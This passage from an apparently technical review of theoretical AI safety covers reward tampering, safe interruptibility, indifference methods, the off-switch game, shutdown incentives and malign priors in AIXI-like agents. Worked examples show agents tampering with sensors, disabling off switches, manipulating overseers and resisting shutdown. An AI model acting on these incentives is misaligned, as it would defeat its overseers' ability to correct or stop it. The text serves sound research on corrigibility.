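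$$\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=\sum_r C(r\mid s)\,C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)$$

The value of an action becomes $\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$, which no longer contains the reward. The agent can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this with checking a fridge for milk, where your belief about whether there is milk should change when you see some, not when you decide to look. Someone who opens the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of their eyes already knows what they will see, so they learn nothing about the fridge's contents.

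They adapted the rule from Armstrong's *Motivated Value Selection* (2015), which studies when agents that learn values have a motive to influence which values they learn. Armstrong's own remedy is an "indifferent" agent without this motive.

Over a longer life, an agent told to maximise utility according to its present beliefs would try to stop learning. Its beliefs would otherwise change, and each version of the agent would want later versions to share its own. Everitt and Hutter's agent avoids this conflict because it scores actions by its future beliefs. Only the rule makes those beliefs equal, on average, to its present ones. But their proof covers only a single action followed by a single reward, so it doesn't establish how the agent would behave over a lifetime.

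The rule also requires the two sets of beliefs to agree exactly wherever there is no tampering. Everitt and Hutter suggest finding a few situations in which the designer knows that the sensor works, and calculating $C$ from the rewards that $B$ predicts there. They tested this in a toy world with ten possible utility functions and seven possible rewards, where two well-chosen situations were enough to calculate $C$. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state whose sensor was stuck at the maximum reward. Under most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states whose sensor worked.

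Beliefs learned from real data would rarely match exactly, so a designer would have to tolerate small differences. In the chess example, a tolerance of 0.05 on each probability would let the agent raise the value of losing from −0.33 to −0.23 by tampering. That would not change its decision here, but it could if two options were nearly equal in value. Everitt and Hutter leave open how well the method works with approximate beliefs.

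The rule also allows some tampering. In the neutral position, both utility functions predict a reward of 0, so the agent may break its sensor so that it always shows 0. The agent gains nothing from this, and Everitt and Hutter assume that it won't tamper unless it deliberately chooses to. They think this assumption is realistic because tampering usually takes effort, though it is less convincing for the robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower.

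### Tracing incentives in a diagram

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues analysed several of these designs with *causal influence diagrams*. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds represent what it maximises, and circles represent everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision.

A diagram of the kitchen robot would show two paths from the robot's action to its reward, one through the state of the kitchen and one through the program that calculates the reward. The robot can have a reason to influence something only if it lies on a path from one of the robot's decisions to its reward. So if the designer removes the path through the program, the robot has no reason to change the program.

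If every path from an item to the reward passes through one of the agent's own later decisions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that item is to get better information from it. These rules can prove that an incentive is absent but not that it is present, because an arrow shows only a possible effect.

Everitt and colleagues use the diagrams to separate two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with its reward function if it improperly changes the program that calculates its reward, or the feedback that trains the program. It tampers with the function's input if it gives the program false information without changing it. A self-driving car does this if it exploits a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

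### Rocks and diamonds

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is

$$R_t=\theta_{\text{diamond}}\times(\text{diamonds in the goal})+\theta_{\text{rock}}\times(\text{rocks in the goal})$$

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so the correct settings are $\theta_{\text{diamond}}=+1$ and $\theta_{\text{rock}}=-1$. The program mistakenly starts with the opposite settings. If the agent steps on the user's tile on its direct route, the user corrects both numbers. Two other tiles let the agent switch each number between +1 and −1 itself.

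An ordinary reward maximiser sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider *current-reward-function optimisation*, an idea they trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. At each step, the agent scores the whole future by the reward function it has now, so giving itself a function that gives higher rewards later doesn't raise its current score.

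The agent's plans can still change when its reward function does. It might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal, receive the correction, and then push them out again. Everitt and colleagues call this time inconsistency and compare two ways of dealing with it. One agent, like the realistic chess agent, foresees that a new reward function would change its later actions. The other plans as if it will always follow its current reward function, although at each step it will follow whichever one it has then.

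Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and all three fit in the goal area. Once the agents have finished moving things, they get these rewards per step:

| Agent | What it does | Reward by its own function | Reward the user intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximiser | Sets both numbers to +1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |
| Foresees the effect of changes | Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
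| Ignores the effect of changes | Accepts the correction and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |

The agent that protects its reward function does even worse than the one that tampers, because the function it protects is wrong. The agent that ignores changes does what the user wants, but ignoring changes also put the ignorant chess agent at risk of damaging itself. Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also note that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes, while some variants of SARSA, a related method, may take them into account.

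Their analysis assumes that a reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could read the function, the agent might change it to convince them the agent would cooperate. For the agent that foresees changes, they also assume that later reward functions reveal nothing useful about how the world works. Otherwise, that agent might alter its function just to learn from the user's reaction.

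An agent that accepts a correction won't necessarily seek one. If the user's tile were a few steps off the direct route, the agent that ignores changes would have no reason to go there and would collect rocks. An agent that tries to learn the user's intended reward function would make the detour. It treats that function as fixed but unknown, so it can't change the function but has a reason to learn more about it. However, the designer has to specify how the user's feedback relates to their wishes, because the agent never observes the intended reward and can't learn the connection from experience. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

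An alternative objective uses the reward function that the user would have provided if the agent had followed a harmless policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. The agent can predict that this function would reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond. It gains nothing by manipulating the user's actual feedback, unless doing so gives it information that improves the prediction. But the agent might forcibly interrogate the user to get such information.

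### Rewarding beliefs instead of observations

None of these changes stops an agent from giving its reward function false information. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles at a time, and its reward is the number of diamonds it sees in the goal area. It can add fake diamonds to its view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping small pictures to a camera lens. If all four visible tiles are in the goal area, the agent can get a reward of 4 from fake diamonds, compared with 1 for delivering one real diamond.

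In principle, a designer can prevent this by basing the reward on the full history of actions and observations. In the example, the agent only has to step up, step right and stop to deliver the diamond, so the designer could reward exactly that sequence. But a designer who already knew the right sequence could program it directly, without a learning agent.

Hibbard's approach is more practical. The agent's reward depends on what it believes about the world, and observations matter only because they keep its beliefs accurate. The agent remembers adding the pictures, so it still believes the diamond is outside the goal and has to move the real diamond to get its reward.

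This works only if the reward function reads the agent's beliefs correctly. Suppose the agent represents its belief as two numbers, where (0.9, 0.1) means a 90 per cent chance that the diamond is in the goal. If further training reverses the order of the numbers, the same belief becomes (0.1, 0.9), and the old reward function reads it as a 10 per cent chance. An agent that foresees this may try to stop its world model from changing. Everitt and colleagues show that, for a fixed reward function, an agent that ignores the effect of such changes has no reason to interfere with its model.

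The agent's beliefs must also include the facts that matter to the designer. A model trained to predict observations will represent a hidden diamond only if the diamond might affect what the agent sees later. If the agent never gets evidence about whether it has done its job, its beliefs can't provide that evidence.

Everitt and colleagues suggest combining belief-based reward with current-reward-function optimisation in an agent that ignores the effect of changes to its reward function. Under their assumptions, this agent has no incentive for either kind of tampering, but it also has no incentive to avoid accidental tampering. If the tile that controls $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ lay on its shortest route to the diamond, it would step on the tile, switch the parameter from +1 to −1, and from then on keep the diamond out of the goal.

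## Would it resist being switched off?

If a robot starts keeping diamonds out of the goal area, its owner will want to switch it off. Whether AIXI would resist depends on how much reward it expects after being switched off, but its equation has no term for this event. The closest thing is the probability missing from the universal prior because some programs stop producing output.

### What death means to AIXI

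Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ and an action $a$, it is

$$L_\nu(h,a)=1-\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)$$

where $e$ runs over every observation and reward that could come next. A policy needs a new observation and reward before it can choose the next action, so if none arrives, the agent never acts again. Martin and colleagues prove that, for an agent that maximises value, this is equivalent to entering a state that it can never leave and that pays 0 at every step. AIXI therefore behaves as if death had a reward of 0, although nobody wrote that number into its design.

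Whether a reward of 0 for death is attractive depends on the agent's other rewards. An agent that earns 0.6 per step would lose reward by dying. If we subtract 1 from every reward it earns while alive, the same work earns −0.4 per step, and dying becomes the better option. Subtracting a constant from an agent's rewards normally doesn't change its choices, but it does here because the reward for death stays at 0.

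Suppose a robot's discount factor is 0.99 and, after each step, there is a 1 per cent chance that its operators switch it off for good. Working for a reward of 0.6 per step is then worth 0.30, compared with 0.60 if there were no such risk. If the robot first spends ten steps disabling the switch, earning nothing while the risk continues, the plan is worth 0.49, so it does better to disable the switch. If 1 is subtracted from every reward, carrying on working with the switch in place is worth −0.20. Being switched off is worth 0, so the robot would do better to switch itself off at once.

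Martin and colleagues prove both tendencies for an agent that already knows its environment. If no reward is negative and the agent has some option worth more than 0, it won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. The first theorem doesn't cover actions that only risk death, which the agent may take for a high enough reward.

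They suggest that negative rewards could serve as a tripwire. If rewards make death preferable to survival, an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough, instead of improving itself further. The designer wouldn't have to specify a danger level in advance. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent is itself dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

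AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can't learn from its own death. If it gives equal probability to two environments, one with a 1 per cent chance of death at each step and one that is safe but otherwise identical, only death would be evidence for the risky one. The probability of the risky environment therefore falls as the agent survives, from 50 per cent at the start to 27 per cent after 100 steps and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it actually takes shrinks to zero, even if the true risk doesn't.

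AIXI can still believe that some things would kill it. If it always walks away from a cliff, it never gets evidence about jumping, so it can go on believing that a jump would be fatal. But each time it survived someone pressing a faulty off switch, it would become less convinced that pressing it would be fatal. The same effect weakens the tripwire, because an agent that survives several attempts to destroy itself will conclude that the method doesn't work.

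### Ignorance instead of death

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death. A program that stops printing may just have stopped making predictions. They propose treating the gap as complete ignorance of what comes next. The agent considers every way of filling the gap and judges each policy by the worst of them. This pessimistic expectation is a *Choquet integral*, which for a bounded utility function $u$ is

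$$\oint u\,d\nu=\min_{p\,\in\,\text{Core}(\nu)}\int u\,dp$$

Here $\text{Core}(\nu)$ is the set of all probability distributions that give each event at least as much probability as $\nu$ does.

If no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward, the worst continuation pays 0 forever, so the two readings give every policy the same value. They can differ for other reward ranges, as in Wyeth and Hutter's toy case, where the risky action pays double but ends the interaction half the time:

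| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, with reward 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Ignorance, judged by the worst case | 1 | 4/3 |
| Left out, with the remaining probabilities scaled up | 1 | 2 |

The only rewards in this environment are 1 and 2, so even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step, and the pessimistic agent takes the risk. The last row uses Solomonoff's normalisation, which drops programs that have stopped making predictions, and an agent built that way ignores the gap.

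The worst-case rule also removes the odd effect of subtracting 1 from every reward, because the worst continuation falls by 1 as well and the agent's preferences stay the same. An agent with rewards between −1 and 0 would value the gap at −1 per step and avoid it, so the tripwire would no longer work.

Wyeth and Hutter developed this approach to give AIXI a general utility function in place of reward. Such a function scores whole histories, but some hypotheses predict only the beginning of a history. If we read this as the agent's death, the designer must also score every history that breaks off, and so decide how good or bad it is for the agent to stop at each point. The worst-case rule needs scores only for histories that never end.

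They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the far future make very little difference to the score. Without this condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent doesn't discount and gets $1-1/t$ for first pressing a lever at step $t$, it can always do slightly better by waiting one more step.

The Choquet version also has a computational advantage. If a program can approximate the utility function and the probabilities from below, a program can also approximate the value of a policy from below. The death reading can lose this property when rewards are negative. But Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone doesn't justify pessimism, and they are open to a better-founded way of redistributing the missing probability. Until someone finds one, the designer has to choose how the agent treats that probability.

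### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Operators often want to stop an agent temporarily and then let it continue learning. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, and it gets no reward. This reduces the average reward for going outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the boxes brought in.

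Their remedy is to make the interruption part of the agent instead of part of its environment. When someone presses the button, a separate *interruption policy* temporarily chooses the agent's actions, as if the agent had decided to behave differently. The agent is *safely interruptible* if, despite the interruptions, it learns to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

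Some learners have this property already. Q-learning and Sarsa both estimate the value of an action from the reward $r$ and the estimated value of what follows, but they use different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad\text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Q-learning values the next state $s'$ as if the agent will take the best action there, even if it takes a different one. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, so if an interruption forces a bad action, Sarsa assigns a lower value to the state where that happened.

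In one example, an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can earn 0.9 per step by staying in the first of two rooms, or 1 per step by moving between them. Operators interrupt it in the second room at least half the time, and it earns 0 on an interrupted step. Moving is then worth at most 0.875, less than staying, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. A Q-learning agent still estimates the value of moving at 1. Orseau and Armstrong fix this in Sarsa by updating its estimates with an action drawn from its own policy instead of the forced one.

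Like Sarsa, policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, are not safely interruptible without modification, according to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search for a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible.

Their theorems for Q-learning and the repaired Sarsa assume a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. The button therefore can't always work, because the agent might then never explore the situations in which people press it. The probability that a press takes effect must start below 1 and rise towards 1. In one version, the chance of failure in a given state is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to that state, and can be as low as 1 per cent after 10,000 visits.

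Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve for universal agents. Orseau and Armstrong call AIXI "not a good candidate" because it doesn't explore enough to be asymptotically optimal. They instead use an agent from Lattimore and Hutter that works through a fixed list of computable environments and follows the best policy for the first one that fits its history. At random times, the agent also takes a short burst of random actions. These bursts grow longer over time, and the chance of starting one at step $t$ is about $1/(2\sqrt t)$.

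The theorem covers all deterministic computable environments. It guarantees only *weak* asymptotic optimality, meaning the agent's average shortfall goes to zero, though it may do badly at particular times. The button works with probability $1-1/\log(t+1)$, which is 86 per cent after a thousand steps, 93 per cent after a million, and 99 per cent after about $10^{43}$. Orseau and Armstrong don't know whether a faster schedule would keep the guarantee.

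The agent may also take extremely long to learn. Suppose it can rule out a wrong environment only by taking ten specific actions in a row, with four options at each step. A burst of random actions would contain the right sequence about once in a million tries. If someone holds down the button throughout, the chance that all ten steps go uninterrupted is about 4 in a trillion at step one million. The proof works because an agent that lives forever gets infinitely many tries.

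Even so, the result refutes the claim that every sufficiently intelligent agent must learn to resist its operators. This agent has no reason to disable the button because it plans as if nobody will press it again.

### Making shutdown worth the same as carrying on

Indifference methods aim for a similar result by adjusting the reward. A designer could give a robot that receives 0.6 per step the same 0.6 after shutdown. But if the robot later expected 0.8 per step from staying on, it would resist shutdown, and if it expected 0.4, it would try to get itself switched off. The designer therefore has to keep the shutdown reward equal to what the robot expects from staying on.

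Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe such a payment for an agent that changes from one reward function $R$ to another, $R'$. At the moment of the change it receives a *corrective reward*

$$C=V^*(R)-V(R')$$

where $V^*(R)$ is the most it could still have earned under the old function and $V(R')$ is what it expects to earn under the new one. The agent can then neither gain nor lose by the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that it acts optimally for $R$ until the change and for $R'$ afterwards, in a setting where it knows how its world works.

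They illustrate the method with a robot that hands out wristbands at a concert to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It guesses ages correctly two-thirds of the time. It earns 1 for each drink it serves to a guest with a wristband, and loses 1 if a person finds a mistake, but people check only 1 per cent of guests. Giving wristbands to guests who look old enough earns about 0.50 per guest. Giving everybody a wristband earns 0.99, so the robot does that. If the designer adds a corrective reward when the robot moves from the door to the bar, the robot no longer gains by handing out extra wristbands to serve more drinks later, and it goes back to judging guests by appearance.

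Another method makes the agent act as if some event will never happen. The designer gives it a fixed reward whenever the event occurs, so its actions in that case don't affect its reward. This works only for events whose probability the agent can't influence. A decision to press an off switch usually depends on what the agent has been doing, so a designer can't simply apply the method to the switch.

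An agent that disregards the possibility of being switched off can still cause harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent that disbelieves in an event will bet against it at any odds. Suppose a robot can finish a job slightly faster by leaving a gas valve open until the end. If it disregards shutdown, it will open the valve, and switching it off halfway through will leave a gas leak. Orseau and Armstrong see a similar problem with planned interruptions. If a robot is stopped at 2 a.m. every night, it should prepare for this, which Orseau and Armstrong think may require a completely different solution.

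An indifferent agent also has no reason to keep the switch in working order. If it learns that it could use the switch's cable for its work, it will take the cable. It has no reason to preserve the corrective reward either, because deleting it would not lower the agent's expected reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore suggest changing the formula slightly so that the agent prefers to keep the corrective reward.

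Indifference therefore falls short of *corrigibility*. *Interruptibility* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a corrigible agent as an advanced agent that lets its creators correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. Armstrong and O'Rourke use the word for an agent that actively helps people guide it towards better rewards, and they hope that further research will produce such an agent.

### Uncertainty as a reason to wait

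In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues look for an agent that has a positive incentive to keep its off switch working. Their robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing exactly what that utility is. It has a plan worth $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the plan and wait, leaving the person free to switch it off.

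A perfectly rational person lets the plan go ahead only if $U$ is at least 0. The robot then has nothing to fear from the switch, because the person uses it only when the plan would do harm. Compared with its next best option, waiting gains the robot

$$\Delta=\min\big\{\,\mathbb E[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbb E[\max(-U,0)]\,\big\}$$

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that the plan could be either good or bad.

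For example, suppose a good plan is worth 10 and a bad one −20. The table gives the value of acting at once and of waiting, first for a person who always judges correctly and then for one who makes the wrong choice 5 per cent of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait, person always right | Wait, person wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
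| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

When the robot is 80 per cent confident in its action, it has a strong reason to wait for a person's decision, even if that person is fallible. Above about 97.4 per cent, it does better by bypassing a fallible person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty waits only for a perfectly rational person. They accept that deference is sometimes wrong. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to school shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

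They also analyse a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The gain from waiting is then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\frac{d\pi}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the person allows a plan of value $U$, and $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because the person is more likely to allow a better plan. The second is what the robot would lose if the person's choice had nothing to do with the plan.

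With a rational person and a mean of 1, the gain from waiting is 0.083 when the standard deviation is 1. Halving the standard deviation reduces the gain to 0.004, and halving it again leaves about 0.000002. As the robot learns what people want, its reason to preserve the switch becomes so small that a small chance of human error is enough to outweigh it.

A robot that is confident because its designer gave it a bad model of human wishes has the same reason to bypass the switch as one that is confident and right. Designers can't solve this problem just by making the robot more uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot with too much uncertainty produces less value for people, and that this loss grows as it has more actions to choose from.

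They also note that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in their game. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, use that source to find out what the person wants, and then decide for itself whether to stop.

### Agents with a settled goal

AIXI is uncertain about its environment but not about its objective, which is to maximize reward. If its owner reaches for the switch, AIXI may learn something about the future, but it can't learn that its objective is wrong. So the off-switch game gives it no reason to defer to its owner.

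Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, generalises this point to any capable agent that considers its goal settled and sees no value in being corrected. If the goal takes time and doesn't depend on the welfare of the people who can override the agent, the agent can expect to achieve less of it while they have that power. It therefore has an incentive to weaken their control if it expects to gain more than it loses by doing so. An agent that is uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game, can instead expect to achieve more if people keep the power to override it.

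An agent with a correctly specified goal of human welfare may still have an incentive to resist being switched off. It wouldn't kill people, but it might manipulate the few who control the switch. If 100 overseers serve 8 billion people and the goal counts everyone equally, harm to the overseers affects only one 80-millionth of the population, so a small improvement for everybody else could outweigh it. Clark's calculation assumes that the harm doesn't spread beyond the overseers and that welfare adds up across people.

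Clark also reviews earlier theorems. In 2021, Turner and colleagues proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which shutdown prevents. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued formally that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. These results describe what is typical across many possible goals, so they don't show what a particular agent will do. Clark's argument gives the direction of the incentive for one agent but not its size.

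*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that both informal and formal versions of the problem need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of existential catastrophe. It also argues that the technical solutions make systems perform considerably worse, which fits the loss of value that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found when they made their robot more uncertain.

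Clark's argument assumes that the agent can rank any two outcomes or regard them as equally good. The philosopher Elliott Thornley's proposal for shutdown gives the agent *incomplete* preferences, so that for some pairs of outcomes it does neither. An agent that is indifferent between two options will choose whichever one comes with a small bonus, as the robot did when it took the cable. An agent with incomplete preferences may still have no preference after one option improves slightly, so a small bonus need not give it a reason to interfere with the switch. AIXI can't have incomplete preferences, because its equation gives every plan a number and it always chooses the plan with the highest one.

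## Can its prior and its exploration be made safe?

The value AIXI assigns to each plan depends on its prior, and the prior depends on the universal machine $U$ that runs its programs. For prediction, the choice of machine hardly matters, because switching machines changes the number of mistakes by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee, because an agent sees only what follows from the action it took, while a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

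### A belief the agent never tests

Leike and Hutter's main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Take any computable policy $\pi$, however bad, and imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ for as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. The dogmatic prior combines the two:

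$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is a valid universal prior because it still gives every computable environment some weight. With $\varepsilon = 1/9$, the agent is 90 per cent confident that deviating from $\pi$ leads to ruin.

Suppose a robot's routine earns 0.2 per step, and a better routine would earn 1. The robot is 90 per cent confident that it is in the ruinous environment, where deviating from its routine would earn nothing. If it isn't, deviating would earn at most 1. It therefore expects at most 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 from deviating, so it keeps to its routine. While it does so, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so nothing it sees can change its confidence. It learns to predict its reward of 0.2 correctly but never discovers the better routine.

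The robot will leave its routine only if it comes to expect 0.1 or less from it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers this threshold. At $\varepsilon = 1/999$, the robot would stay for anything above 0.001.

Leike and Hutter think a machine this strange should count as unnatural, but they know of no good definition of a natural one. One possible test is whether the chosen machine and some ordinary machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. For $\varepsilon = 1/9$, running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes only about 4 extra bits. The translator in the other direction has to contain $\pi$, so it is long if $\pi$ is complicated but can be short if $\pi$ is "do nothing". The test also assumes that we already have an ordinary machine to compare with. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate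 each other, but no stable set of weights exists.

The problem affects Bayesian agents in general if someone can reweight the prior freely. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to agents whose own mixture is not among the environments they consider.

### What is left of AIXI's optimality

In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by the value it achieves in the universal mixture. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses the same machine as AIXI. If the machines differ, an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

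One can also leave AIXI unchanged and choose a test on which it scores badly. Suppose 99.9 per cent of the test's weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. AIXI then scores less than 0.001, and every policy that starts differently scores more than 0.999. With a suitable choice of universal machine, even a policy that does nothing can score as close to the maximum as one likes.

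AIXI is also Pareto optimal, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the policy's action where the two first differ, and 0 forever if it takes the rival's. It is still true that no agent can expect more reward than AIXI, but only when environments are weighted by AIXI's own prior.

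If the agent has a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, the prior can make it indifferent between all its possible actions. Leike and Hutter describe a machine that reads $m$ bits from the start of each program and uses them to scramble the agent's $m$ actions. The prior gives every scrambling the same weight, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does, and its behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

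So whoever chooses the prior partly determines the agent's behaviour. A designer might even deliberately use a dogmatic prior to keep AIXI to a trusted routine. The agent would then be about as safe as the routine but no more useful than it.

### Could reasoners inside the hypotheses exploit the prior?

In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior could be dangerous even if nobody picks a bad machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

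The prior penalises long programs but not slow ones, and some short programs simulate whole universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules and can form very complex patterns. He guesses that it might take about 16 bytes to specify the rules, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and a way of reading off an output. He considers 10 to 1,000 bytes a reasonable range for such universes in general.

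If intelligent beings with goals evolve in one of these universes, they may work out that their physics is simple. They could then infer that a program simulating their universe has some weight in the universal prior, and that people elsewhere may be using that prior to make decisions. The program has to read its output from some part of the simulated universe, such as one cell at regular intervals. The beings can control the program's predictions by controlling that cell.

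To gain influence over AIXI, they would simulate AIXI's world and make their output match what AIXI observes. AIXI's updates would then never rule out their program. When an important decision came up, they could change the output so that the action they preferred seemed to lead to high reward.

This matters only if their program has a large share of the weight. The argument that it might rests on how many bits it takes to locate the agent. An ordinary hypothesis has to include the laws of physics and then pick out the stream of data that reaches the agent. The simulated reasoners can choose whichever output channel takes the fewest bits to describe. They can also concentrate on the decisions they care about. Xu guesses that they would target only the universes where people use a machine on which the reasoners' own universe is simple, which he puts at between one in a million and one in a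 billion of all universes, and perhaps one in a thousand decisions there. That would multiply their weight in those decisions by between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

A difference of a few bits can determine whether the reasoners control the prediction. If the ordinary hypothesis takes 1,000 bits and the reasoners' program effectively takes 990, their program has 1,024 times as much weight and they control 99.9 per cent of the prediction. If their program effectively takes 1,010 bits, they control 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows how to calculate whether their program is effectively shorter than the ordinary hypothesis.

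Some objections are weaker than they first appear. One is that a program that predicts correctly and then starts deceiving must be longer than one that only predicts correctly, because it has to contain an instruction to switch. Xu answers that the program needs no such instruction, because it simulates a universe whose inhabitants decide to switch. Another is that reasoners with different goals would cancel each other out. But a single simple universe might dominate, because each extra bit halves a program's weight. A hundred equally influential civilisations could also avoid cancelling out by each acting with a probability of 1 per cent.

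The amount of computation required is a more serious difficulty. The reasoners have to simulate other worlds accurately enough to know what AIXI has seen, which may depend on many historical accidents. Participants in the discussion of nostalgebraist's *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) dispute whether understanding a predictor well enough to control it can take much less computing power than running it. A defender of the argument replies that problems nearly always have both efficient and inefficient solutions, so such gaps in computing power are common.

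Perhaps the best objection is that a program without any reasoners could save the same bits as the reasoners do. In the comments on *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a defender describes how the reasoners would choose their targets. They would sample civilisations, find the data to which those civilisations apply Solomonoff's method, and weight each case partly by how much the reasoners would gain from corrupting it. If this selection can be described in a few bits, a short program could make it directly and then predict honestly. Defenders answer that the reasoners can work out which decisions are important, whereas the honest program has to contain a definition of importance.

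Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, still has many reservations about the argument but came to take it more seriously because the universal prior doesn't favour hypotheses in which the predictor is a computer inside the world it predicts. Any real predictor is inside its world, so the prior starts with a mistake that someone might exploit. A sceptic commenting on the post expects the argument to fail when someone tries to formalise it, and adds that a real robot could run only an approximation, which may or may not have the same weakness. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that a more general argument, which doesn't depend on the universal prior, can replace this one.

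AIXI seems more exposed to the reasoners than a pure predictor is. They can mislead a predictor only rarely, because each time the next observation contradicts their program and it loses its weight. But if they make AIXI believe that some action leads to ruin, AIXI avoids the action and never finds out that the prediction was false, as with the dogmatic prior.

A *speed prior*, which also penalises programs for running a long time, might help. Civilisations take a long time to evolve, so this should reduce the weight of programs that simulate them, although Xu warns that a universe with very fast reasoners might still outweigh the alternatives. Other researchers have proposed a prior that penalises memory use. Xu also suggests choosing the machine $U$ at random, using precise historical data that would take a lot of computation to simulate, so that no civilisation could tell which version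 of the prior to target.

### When AIXI stops exploring

A bad prior does lasting harm because AIXI may not explore enough to correct it. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two standards for an agent that eventually learns to act well. Both compare the value of its policy $\pi$ with the best possible value $V^*$ in the true environment $\mu$, given the history $h_t$ so far. The agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment it might face,

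$$V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\;\to\;0$$

It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if this gap goes to zero on average:

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[V^*_\mu(h_t)-V^\pi_\mu(h_t)\Big]\;\to\;0$$

An agent that presses the worse of two buttons at steps 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the better one at all other times, meets the weak standard there but not the strong one.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010) refuted this in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. According to Lattimore and Hutter, the key idea of his proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring, and the result covers every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior.

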